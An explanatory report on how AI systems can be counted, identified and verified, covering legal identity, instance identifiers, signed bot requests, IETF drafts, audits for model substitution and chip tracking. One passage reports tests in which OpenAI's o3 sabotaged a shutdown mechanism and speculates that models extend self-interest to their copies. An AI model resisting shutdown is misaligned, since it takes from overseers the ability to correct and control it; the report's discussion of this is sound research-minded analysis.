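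The blogger Ben Congdon complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely sidesteps the interesting problems. That may be a fair criticism of the philosophy, but the mechanics are the useful part for record-keeping, because a computer can log a change of model or the start of a new conversation but not the arrival of a new mind. A register also doesn't have to count systems in only one way. Beckmann and Butlin mention work by Jones and colleagues, who argue that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts, as the purchasing firm would have to.

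### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers, by contrast, count AIs to decide who should bear the consequences when something goes wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides this into two tasks.

They use "thin" identity to mean a link between each action of an AI and the human principal behind it. Banks similarly verify their customers so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. In the chair example, thin identity would let the supplier identify the firm. It can be hard to establish, because principals who fear liability have reason to hide, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. But thin identity does not require anyone to decide how many agents the firm has.

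"Thick" identity means dividing AIs into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalising humans will not be enough, because a principal may be abroad or bankrupt, and even a careful one cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. But an agent that pursues goals should avoid actions that would make it lose the money or computing power it needs, whether or not it is conscious.

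One paper uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why agents are hard to count. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty, so the law has to tell the two apart. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences and leave Betty free to carry on. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as a single agent and punish both. The right number of agents depends on what the twins want, which their appearance doesn't reveal.

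Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why the task is hard for AI, and the purchasing firm would meet most of them. A copy and its ten helpers form a swarm that could count as one agent or eleven. Agents built on different companies' models may work together so closely that knowing who made each model doesn't show which agents share a goal. The firm can also replace an agent's weights, instructions and memories one at a time, like the planks of the Ship of Theseus, until nothing of the original remains. Some agents exist for minutes and others for years, so a rule written for one sort may not suit the other. When an agent is copied, it may be unclear which copy is the original, especially if each takes a different part of the memory. People cannot read an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour, and two agents with different goals may behave alike.

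Good records would resolve much of this list by showing who started a helper, when the firm replaced a part and which agent a copy came from. But thick identity depends on what an agent is trying to achieve, which records can't show.

The evidence about how AIs treat their own copies is still weak. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But switching to "the machine" made a difference only for o3, and the warning about the only copy had a smaller effect. Models can also respond to a change of wording for reasons unrelated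 to self-interest.

Some legal scholars doubt that the law needs thick identity. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when machines cause harm. Who is right depends largely on how many of these harms humans could reasonably have prevented. If firms can prevent most harms by supervising their agents better, tracing each action to a firm is enough. The case for thick identity gets stronger as agents work for longer without anyone checking.

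Advocates of thick identity propose the algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AIs run. The AIs would have a financial reason to share control only with others that have the same aims. Even these advocates do not propose to measure goals and record them in a register, so an identifier for AI systems can establish thin identity and leave thick identity to other institutions.

### When to issue a new number

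Once a unit has a number, somebody has to decide which changes require a new one. Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part identifier, *system:instance*. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. They propose the following rules for deployers.

| Event | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved conversation | The instance keeps its identifier | None needed |
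| A conversation splits into branches | Each branch gets its own | To the common ancestor |
| Several instances combine into a composite | The composite gets a new one, and its parts keep theirs | To each of the parts |
| A user fine-tunes the system | The system part changes | To the original system |
| The deployer changes the underlying model | The system part changes | Not specified |

These rules are mostly based on what the next person needs to know. A reloaded conversation contains the same history, so any earlier incident is still relevant. Branches share a past but can behave differently after they split, and the parts of a composite may keep running on their own. Fine-tuning can change how a system behaves, so test results for the original may not apply to the fine-tuned version.

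Under these rules, the purchasing firm might have *base:1* for the agent it started with, *base:2* for one copy and *tuned:3* for the copy on the fine-tuned model. The helpers would be *base:4* to *base:13*, each with a link to *base:2*, the copy that started them. That is 13 identifiers, and anyone with access to the links can use them to work out the other counts.

The links also remove the need to decide which copy is the original. Chan and colleagues note that one could define a copy either as a new instance or as a continuation that includes the whole earlier history. With a link to the ancestor, both definitions give the same information, so the firm can choose whether to call *base:1* the original.

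A deployer can apply the rules only to events it sees. A user could combine the answers of two instances in a program on a private computer, and neither deployer would know that a composite existed. A user could also paste an old conversation into a new window, which produces something close to a reloaded instance with no link to the first. Deployers could look for such cases by comparing what each user types into different instances, but Chan and colleagues think measures this invasive may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

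Medical software already has a legal rule of this sort. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives each device an identifier with two parts. The first, the device identifier, stands for a particular manufacturer's product. The second, the production identifier, normally shows the batch or serial number, but for software it shows the version.

A manufacturer of medical software needs a new device identifier when a modification changes the software's original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. The regulation's examples include new or modified algorithms, a new operating platform and new user interfaces. A minor revision, such as a bug fix or a security patch, requires only a new production identifier. Whether a change also requires a new safety assessment is a separate question.

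This rule is a compromise between the two British policies for cars. A large enough change creates a new identity, as it did under the points test, while a smaller change is recorded in a note and leaves the main number the same, as under DVLA's current policy. Chan and colleagues set no such threshold for fine-tuning, so any fine-tuning changes the system part of their identifier.

A threshold works badly if the people applying it can't predict what a change will do. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, and its tests supported that view. Under a similar rule for chatbots, it might have filed the update as a minor revision and kept the main number, even though the model's behaviour had changed for the worse. A strict reading of the rule could count any retraining as modifying an algorithm, but then every update would need a new main number and the distinction between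 major and minor revisions would be of little use.

The two-part design would still have helped. Even a minor revision gets a new production identifier, so users could have seen that the model had changed on 24 or 25 April and compared their experiences of each version. The medical rule's most useful feature for AI is that every change produces a new identifier of some kind, however the manufacturer classifies the change. Its main limitation is that it doesn't distinguish between copies of the same version. Two hospitals running the same release have the same identifier, and the rule would not tell the purchasing firm's ten helpers apart.

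### One identifier or several

These cases suggest that no single identifier will work for everyone. An investigator cannot find the helper that ordered the chairs from a number for the weights, and the developer cannot learn which other firms use the same faulty model from a number for the helper alone. With several linked identifiers, each party could start from the number it has and follow the links to the one it needs, as a carmaker uses a VIN to find an owner's address.

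One good reason to hesitate is that every link is another entry that someone can get wrong or fail to update, as happens with car owners' addresses, and agents change far more often than cars change hands. Another is that an agent may start ten helpers in a second. Storing a permanent record for each would cost money, and nobody outside the firm would ever need the record of a helper that only compared prices internally.

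Links also threaten privacy. Flanagan worries about identifiers that let different services match up one person's activities. An agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history because they may include the person's purpose and limits. For example, an agent might ask for a flight that is under a certain price, suits the traveller's medical condition, and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out. No single airline or hotel needs all of these details, but a shared identifier would help someone combine them. Flanagan also points out that knowing which software made a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without learning who gave it.

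Both objections are stronger against showing the linked identifiers to everyone than against keeping them. The supplier of the chairs needs only one reference number for the order and an assurance that, if there is a dispute, the firm or its deployer can connect that number to the weights, the memory and the name of the employee who set up the agent. The VIN already works in much the same way. An agent could give different services different reference numbers, which would make it harder for them to compare their records of it, but the hotel and airline would then again be unable to tell that they are dealing with the same malfunctioning agent.

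The amount of detail can vary with the stakes. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with limited experiments in settings such as financial transactions and contact with real people. Under that approach, the purchasing firm would put an instance number, linked to the system version and the firm, on every order it sends out, and keep an ordinary internal log for everything else. If the supplier had received such a number with the order for 4,000 chairs, the firm could have traced the order to one helper, then to the copy that started it, and checked whether the other two had the same bad entry in memory.

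## How an identifier can be attached to an AI system and checked

Engineers rely on cryptography to attach an identifier to software, which has no chassis to stamp a number on. Cryptography lets someone make a statement about a file or message that other people can check and can't easily fake.

### From a file of weights to a running service

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Two people with the same file get the same string, and changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different one. A hash is much harder to fake than the VIN's check digit, because SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

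A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights, and anyone with a copy could check their copy against it. This would help with a recall, because a firm could hash the file on its own server and compare the result with the hash in the developer's notice.

The same strictness causes trouble when companies compress a model. Many do this to save memory, storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed file behaves much like the original but has a different hash, so the recall notice would not cover it unless somebody had recorded the link between the two. A hash of the weights also leaves out the system's instructions, tools and memory. A deployer could hash those too, but an agent's memory may change with every task, which would change the hash.

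A hash also doesn't show who vouches for the file. A deployer can show this with a digital signature. The deployer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign a message such as "instance *base:7* runs on the weights with this hash". Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, and the check fails if even one character has been changed.

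An impostor could still publish a public key and claim that it belongs to the deployer. To guard against this, a third party called a certificate authority can sign a certificate stating that a key belongs to a particular website or organisation. A higher authority may vouch for that authority, and the chain ends at a root key that browsers and operating systems already hold. Browsers check web shops this way. A basic website certificate shows only that the key's owner controls the domain name, so fraudsters can get one for a domain they control.

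A deployer with a valid certificate can still publish the hash of an expensive model and run a cheaper one. Hardware attestation makes this harder. A chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the deployer can't extract, and the customer compares that hash with the published one. But the signature covers only the software that the chip measured. A deployer could run one attested server and send some requests to another machine running a cheaper model, so the attested server would also have to sign each answer.

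### An ID for an instance

Chan and colleagues combine some of these tools in a design for AI IDs. Each ID holds an identifier, in the *system:instance* form, and a set of attributes. An attribute is any other information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance, such as past incidents, test results, its system prompt or the other instances it has started. They suggest that a first version include or link to a system card (a document describing the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

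Keeping the attributes separate from the identifier avoids the trouble that the VIN's built-in description caused. A deployer can record an incident without renumbering the instance, and can show different attributes to different people. For example, a system prompt might contain both a traveller's medical details and signs that somebody has tampered with the agent, but a hotel needs to know only about the tampering.

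An ID is useful only if it reaches the hotel unchanged, comes from its supposed author and belongs to the instance making the booking. For each condition, Chan and colleagues describe an attack that could violate it and suggest an existing tool to counter the attack.

| Attack | In the hotel example | Existing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Somebody deletes an incident from the ID on its way to the hotel | TLS, the encryption that protects HTTPS websites |
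| ID spoofing | Somebody invents an ID and claims that the travel company issued it | A digital signature, with a third party vouching for the key |
| Instance spoofing | Somebody copies the travel company's genuine ID and uses it for another agent | A verifiable link between the ID and a particular output, as in C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from |

Instance spoofing, like cloning a car, copies a genuine ID, so every check on the ID alone succeeds. Software has an advantage over cars because a signature can cover the booking as well as the ID. A thief who copies the ID from one booking can't use it for another booking without also stealing the private key.

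Cryptography can't make an ID's author trustworthy or careful. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated its system card since the original release. An ID linked to that card would have passed every check while describing an older version. Chan and colleagues also worry that people will trust IDs too much. If an attacker's agent used a stolen ID to send spam, an innocent user might have to prove that the ID system had failed. They therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

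### One signed request, from agent to shop

Part of this design already exists in working software. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that bots use to sign their requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current version and lists several programs that implement it. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

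Websites now mostly recognise bots by an easily copied name or by their internet address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers. Suppose the purchasing agent from the chair example wants to look at an office chair in an online shop that has no record of the agent.

1. The agent's deployer has already created a pair of keys. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard location on its own website.
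2. The agent prepares its request and signs the shop's domain name together with the address of the deployer's website. The signature also covers the times at which it starts and expires, and a hash of the public key, called a thumbprint.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, these details and the deployer's address attached.
4. The shop fetches the key directory over HTTPS, unless it has a recent copy, and uses the thumbprint to find the right key.
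5. The shop checks the signature and the expiry time. It can then serve the page, limit how many requests it accepts from that deployer or block it.

The shop knows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. If it dealt with the same address last month, it can treat the sender as the same party, even if the deployer has replaced its keys since. The two sides needed no earlier contact, which was one of the aims of the design.

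The shop still doesn't know who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request. Meunier and Major state all three limits explicitly. The required fields also don't include the model, the hash of its weights or an instance number, although a deployer may sign extra information. This is like reading the manufacturer code in a VIN but not the serial number. A deployer that wants shops to tell two of its agents apart should give each its own keys and directory. That is practical for two products but hardly practical for ten helpers that exist for a few seconds.

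The signature may also cover less than the shop assumes. If the agent signs only the required parts of a request, the same signature is valid for a request to any page on the shop's site, with any content, until it expires. The signature in Meunier and Major's sample request expires after just over three hours, and they recommend a limit of 24 hours. Someone who saw the request for the chair's page could copy its signature onto an order for 4,000 chairs. HTTPS hides the request from most outsiders, but not from a company that handles the shop's traffic.

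An agent can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and a hash of the content. Signing these is optional, partly because most bots only read pages. A shop may ask for a signature that covers them, and should do so if it takes orders.

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The deployer can remove the key from the directory, but a shop with a saved copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until that copy expires. The sample directory allows copies to last for a day.

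According to IETF (2025) minutes of a November 2025 meeting in Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland warned of impersonation, because anyone can publish another party's public key at their own address. Others asked the group to define the problem first, and Brian Campbell suggested an existing method that needs fewer resources.

An attacker can't sign with a copied public key, but could still fool a shop that keeps careless records. Suppose the attacker publishes a key of their own and the shop saves it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names the purchasing agent's deployer as the sender. If the shop looks up keys by thumbprint alone, it finds the attacker's key, sees that the signature is valid and blames the deployer. Meunier and Major now require shops to look up the address and the key together.

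### Competing proposals and their status

The IETF publishes its finished documents as RFCs, some of which are standards. Until then, a document is an Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit an individual draft, and an earlier version of Web Bot Auth, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), carries the IETF's notice that it has "no formal standing in the IETF standards process". A working group can adopt a draft, which means the group has agreed to develop it, but the draft still isn't a standard. Every draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.

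Web Bot Auth has got as far as adoption by an IETF working group. The document history for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) dates the group's first version to 1 September 2026. It builds on a general method of signing web requests that has been an RFC since February 2024. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), an individual draft, proposes adding a card that gives a bot's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests.

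Another group, the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), starts from the programs inside a company's systems. Engineers call a running program a workload and already give each one an identifier and credentials, so that the program that takes orders, for example, can check that it is connected to the one that charges cards. According to the minutes of the group's June 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026), speakers argued that agents are workloads and need stable identifiers that others can verify.

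*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Okta, applies this idea to agents without a new protocol. According to API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, the draft gives each agent exactly one identifier, which it keeps for as long as the workload's identity lasts. This suits a firm that wants to know which of its agents did something. An outside shop would first need a reason to trust whoever issued the identifier, whereas Web Bot Auth lets it check a stranger's signature straight away.

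WIMSE's own documents are further along but were still unfinished in July 2026. According to the IETF notes, comments on its credentials draft were still being addressed then, in the hope of finishing before the November meeting.

Two individual drafts propose something closer to a number plate office. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) would give each agent a permanent identifier in one global register and let competing registrars enrol agents. Like a plain serial number, the identifier contains no date, issuer or description. At the two strongest levels of assurance, an agent must prove that it controls a physical security chip or token, and each chip or token can support only one identity. The design also has a software-only level with no such guarantee. A chip shows who controls a key but not which model is using it. Drake works for a company that has already built a version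 of the system.

Sogomonian's (2026) draft, *AIID*, includes an organisation's name in each identifier, as in *aiid.acme.robot-01*. Developers, vendors and operators could all register, so "acme" might be the developer of one robot and the operator of another. If Acme were the operator and sold its robot, the identifier would become misleading. A VIN doesn't have this problem because it identifies the car's manufacturer, which never changes. Sogomonian would also let the registry or the organisation cancel an identifier permanently, while Drake's draft would let nobody erase or revoke one. Sogomonian doesn't specify who would run the registry.

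| Proposal | What it identifies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The web address that publishes a bot's keys | Working group draft |
| WIMSE | A running program | Set of working group drafts |
| Kasselman and colleagues | An agent, treated as a running program | Individual draft |
| Drake | An agent that persists through changes of name, key and hardware | Individual draft |
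| Sogomonian | An agent, robot or other system, named under an organisation | Individual draft, due to expire on 9 December |

None of these proposals is a standard, and the field has so many that people confuse them. The IETF (2026) minutes of a June meeting on OAuth mention several people using the same acronym for different proposals. Someone there asked whether the group could settle on WIMSE identities "and be done". The minutes also mention a proposal that uses separate identifiers for an instance and its class, much as Chan and colleagues do.

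The subject came up again at IETF 127 in November 2026. Flanagan describes the joint discussion between the OAuth and WIMSE groups and an exploratory session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft from May, had proposed linking records of what a user wanted, what the user authorised and what the agent did. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use such mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them. A service that only has to manage its traffic may not need to identify an agent.

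### Does the provider serve the model it names?

A signature from a deployer doesn't show which model wrote the answer. Customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, so they can't hash the model file on the provider's server. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider may advertise one model but use another, such as a smaller one from the same family, deliberately or by mistake. A good audit must rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a substitution and still work when the provider tries to evade it.

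Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed an early method, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. It collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. A failed test shows that the two sources differ but doesn't identify what the provider is running.

Model fingerprinting tries to identify a model. The tool LLMmap sends the model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with a database of answers from known models. It reports the closest match and a distance. A large distance means that even the closest match is poor.

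In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in 187 academic papers, including 116 accepted by journals or conferences. They tested eight models at each of three popular services.

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 combinations to the wrong model. Two services selling GPT-5 gave answers that looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three combinations matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. LLMmap matched all eight models correctly when Zhang and colleagues tested them through the developers' own APIs.

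Saving money doesn't explain every mismatch, because some services appeared to supply a larger model than the customer ordered. One service's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o. The tool may have misidentified the models, or the services may have made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence rather than proof, and they don't claim to know what the operators intended.

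Even a correct fingerprint match doesn't guarantee the same performance. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37 percent through them, against 84 percent through Google. The services may have changed the settings or the instructions, which the test can't detect. A customer who compares test scores instead might not notice a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o-mini at one service, scored within two points of it on a set of hard science questions.

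To measure how often the methods err, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest services and three dishonest ones of their own.

| Method | Honest service wrongly flagged | Substitution missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

If all 24 combinations had supplied the advertised model and LLMmap's error rate had held, LLMmap would have flagged about one of them rather than 11. Widespread substitution at these three services is therefore likely. The result can't be used to estimate a rate for the industry, because the services are unofficial sellers and most shadow API operators don't reveal who they are.

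The same error rates would cause more trouble in a routine check of respectable providers. If ten out of 1,000 services cheated, LLMmap would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 30 honest ones, so three in four alarms would be false. American title offices have the same difficulty with mismatched VINs. The controlled trial also included only three kinds of substitution, and other research has shown that a provider can fake a fingerprint.

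Providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model are harder to catch than those that send all of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this partial substitution. Honest providers complicate the test because they run the same model with different settings, such as how random its word choices are or how strongly it avoids repeating itself. Mei and colleagues reasoned that a change in settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model leaves a few answers that look odd on their own.

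Their test needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs the claimed model over each answer to see how surprising it finds every token. The surprise *s* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token. The auditor subtracts the average surprise *H* that the model would expect at that point, adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread:

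*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise at each token. A token with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6. If the expected surprise is 1.0, the excess is 3.6. In a hypothetical answer of 25 tokens with a variance of 1 each, five such tokens would give a *z* of 18 divided by 5, or 3.6, if the other 20 were average.

The auditor next adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the scores of all 200 answers center on zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Any answer that still scores above 3 counts as odd. The auditor flags the provider if it returns more odd answers than the claimed model normally would under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and answer length.

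Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They had already classed these services as honest, based on the providers' published information and a short check. In repeated simulated audits built from the services' real answers, no service was flagged in more than 6.9 percent of them. This result supports the classification but can't confirm it, because the test misses some substitutes.

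To test detection, Mei and colleagues mixed in answers from cheaper models. When they replaced one answer in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one chip. After the researchers adjusted Model Equality Testing and a newer method from 2025 to tolerate the same honest settings, neither detected any substitutions in the main short-answer trials.

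The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up it caught at most 7 percent of cases, even with a quarter of the answers replaced. A customer may lose little from a substitute that behaves so similarly, but the difference between releases matters a great deal in a recall, because a flaw may affect one release and not the next. Hashes would immediately distinguish the two files, but only the provider can calculate them.

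Testing the weights alone is hard. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, even though it may have been running exactly the model it advertised.

This test can't be used on closed models such as GPT and Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking hosted models through the summaries of their reasoning that users can see, arguing that audits of ordinary output are often easy to evade. Cai and colleagues also looked at hardware attestation, which avoids guessing the model from its text but requires the provider's cooperation. Any outside audit also covers only the period in which it runs, so a provider could pass and then change models the next day.

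### Systems that people run themselves

All of this assumes a deployer that can sign for the system or be tested by an auditor. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs an agent on a private computer has no such deployer. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details of this case to later work, but they warn that if shops and banks began to require IDs, such users would be locked out or would have to go through a deployer.

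They suggest borrowing from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues website certificates automatically. A similar service could work with the software people use to run models, so that a user could request an ID and attach it to an agent. Web Bot Auth already comes close, because anyone with a website can publish a key and sign requests with it. Drake's register would also accept a home user's agent, at the software-only level or, with a suitable security chip, at a higher one.

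However, a key that belongs to one person makes that person easy to track. Meunier and Major recommend using keys for a company or a role, but this doesn't help someone running a single agent at home. The Web Bot Auth group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) included a separate proposal for authenticating bots anonymously.

Self-issued IDs also can't show which model is running. The user could sign the hash of a well-tested model and run an altered copy, and no company would have a contract or a reputation at stake. If the agent misbehaved and shops blocked its address, the user could register another domain and start again with a clean record. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. With Drake's one identity per chip, the user would have to buy new hardware rather than a new domain name to start again.

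## Identifying the chips that AI runs on

Chips are the part of AI most like cars. Only a few firms can make the best ones, and each chip is a separate object that its owner can resell. Models mostly run on AI accelerators, which are chips built to do many simple calculations at once. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for computer games, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known. Nobody can copy an accelerator the way they copy a file of weights, so a number on a chip can identify it much as a VIN identifies a car.

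The United States wants to know where AI chips go because it restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, enforces the restrictions. Most proposals for tracking chips come from people who want to help BIS catch smugglers, or from researchers who want countries to be able to check that others keep their promises about AI.

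### Serial numbers and secret keys

An accelerator has a serial number, which the manufacturer often burns into the chip so that an inspector can read it both by eye and with software. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses this number as the starting point of a plan for checking compliance with rules on AI training. The server that holds the chip and the box it came in usually have their own numbers on stickers.

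Manufacturers also embed a unique secret cryptographic key in each modern accelerator, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The manufacturer can then sign a certificate, much like a website's, stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular serial number.

Deployers can use remote attestation to show which device is responding as well as what software it is running. The check typically has five steps.

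1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, usually together with a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
3. The chip returns the signature and its certificate.
4. The computer checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature.
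5. The inspector looks up the serial number to see who should have the chip.

The random number prevents an owner from recording one answer, selling the chip and replaying the answer later. A valid answer shows that the chip holding that key is switched on and connected, but not where the chip is or who is using it.

The key isn't perfectly safe either. Shavit points out that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and the owner always has that access. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, so an inspector has a good chance of noticing afterwards.

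### Real labels on false servers

A criminal case in New York shows why a serial number on a sticker is weak evidence. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted GPUs to China. The details below are allegations from the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

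A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. At least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The announcement doesn't include the number of chips or how much of the $2.5 billion total reached China.

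The defendants filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later inspection by the Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas and their boxes.

This fraud was the reverse of VIN cloning, because the genuine serial numbers stayed at the documented location on worthless replicas while the real servers went to China. Looking for duplicate numbers would not have exposed it, because nobody was registering the servers in China. An attestation request probably would have, since a dummy has no working chip to sign the answer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and examine its stickers for tampering. Serial numbers would serve as a first screen, and attestation of a powered-on chip would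 provide confirmation.

Within two weeks, prosecutors announced another case, about an alleged plan to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers failed its checks and got no GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Until the first indictments in 2025, the company had argued that there was no such smuggling, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Yet Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling restricted Nvidia chips.

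### A register of chips

Shavit's plan includes a "chip owner directory" that would track chips from the factory onward. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so monitors could count the chips as they came off the production line and then follow them through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identifier to that owner, who would have to report any later sale or loss.

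DVLA's register also depends on such reports. Chips are easier to follow than cars at first because data-centre operators buy most of them and already keep inventories. Resold chips are harder to follow. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. American export law applies to the resellers too, but checking their records may require the cooperation of foreign governments.

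Shavit would therefore test the directory with random inspections, which car registers mostly lack. The inspector picks serial numbers from the directory and asks to see those chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. If the owner can show them, it hasn't secretly sold them.

The inspector doesn't need to see every chip. Suppose an owner has 1,000 chips in the directory and has secretly sold 50 of them. Each random pick has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that 45 picks all do so is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent, so 45 inspections give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. In general, to detect a problem affecting a share *q* of the chips with probability *p*, the inspector needs *n* checks, where

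*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 5,000 chips were missing from 100,000, 45 checks would still be enough.

### Inspecting chips for forbidden training

Shavit applies this arithmetic to the harder task of catching an owner who breaks a rule by training a large model. Each chip's firmware would save a hash of part of the model's weights at random times, about once every ten days. An inspector could later use these hashes to find out what the chip had been doing.

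If an owner with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips spends a year training a model the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, the job needs 82 of the chips. Over a month, each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one hash, so a randomly chosen chip from the 1,000 holds evidence with probability 0.082 × 0.95, or 0.078. The formula gives ln 0.1 / ln 0.922 = 28.4, so the inspector needs 29 checks a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Shavit's own figures for this and other training runs are as follows.

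| Training run to catch | H100 chips needed for a year | Checks a year if the owner has 1,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 82 | 29 | 2,980 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 314 | 7 | 771 |

The smaller a training run is, the more chips an inspector has to check at random to catch it. To find a run the size of GPT-3, the inspector would have to examine about a quarter of the owner's chips each year. As algorithms improve, training a model of the same ability takes fewer chips, so the run becomes harder to catch.

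Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ calculations would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that every chip is in the directory. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find some of them.

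### Later versions of the register

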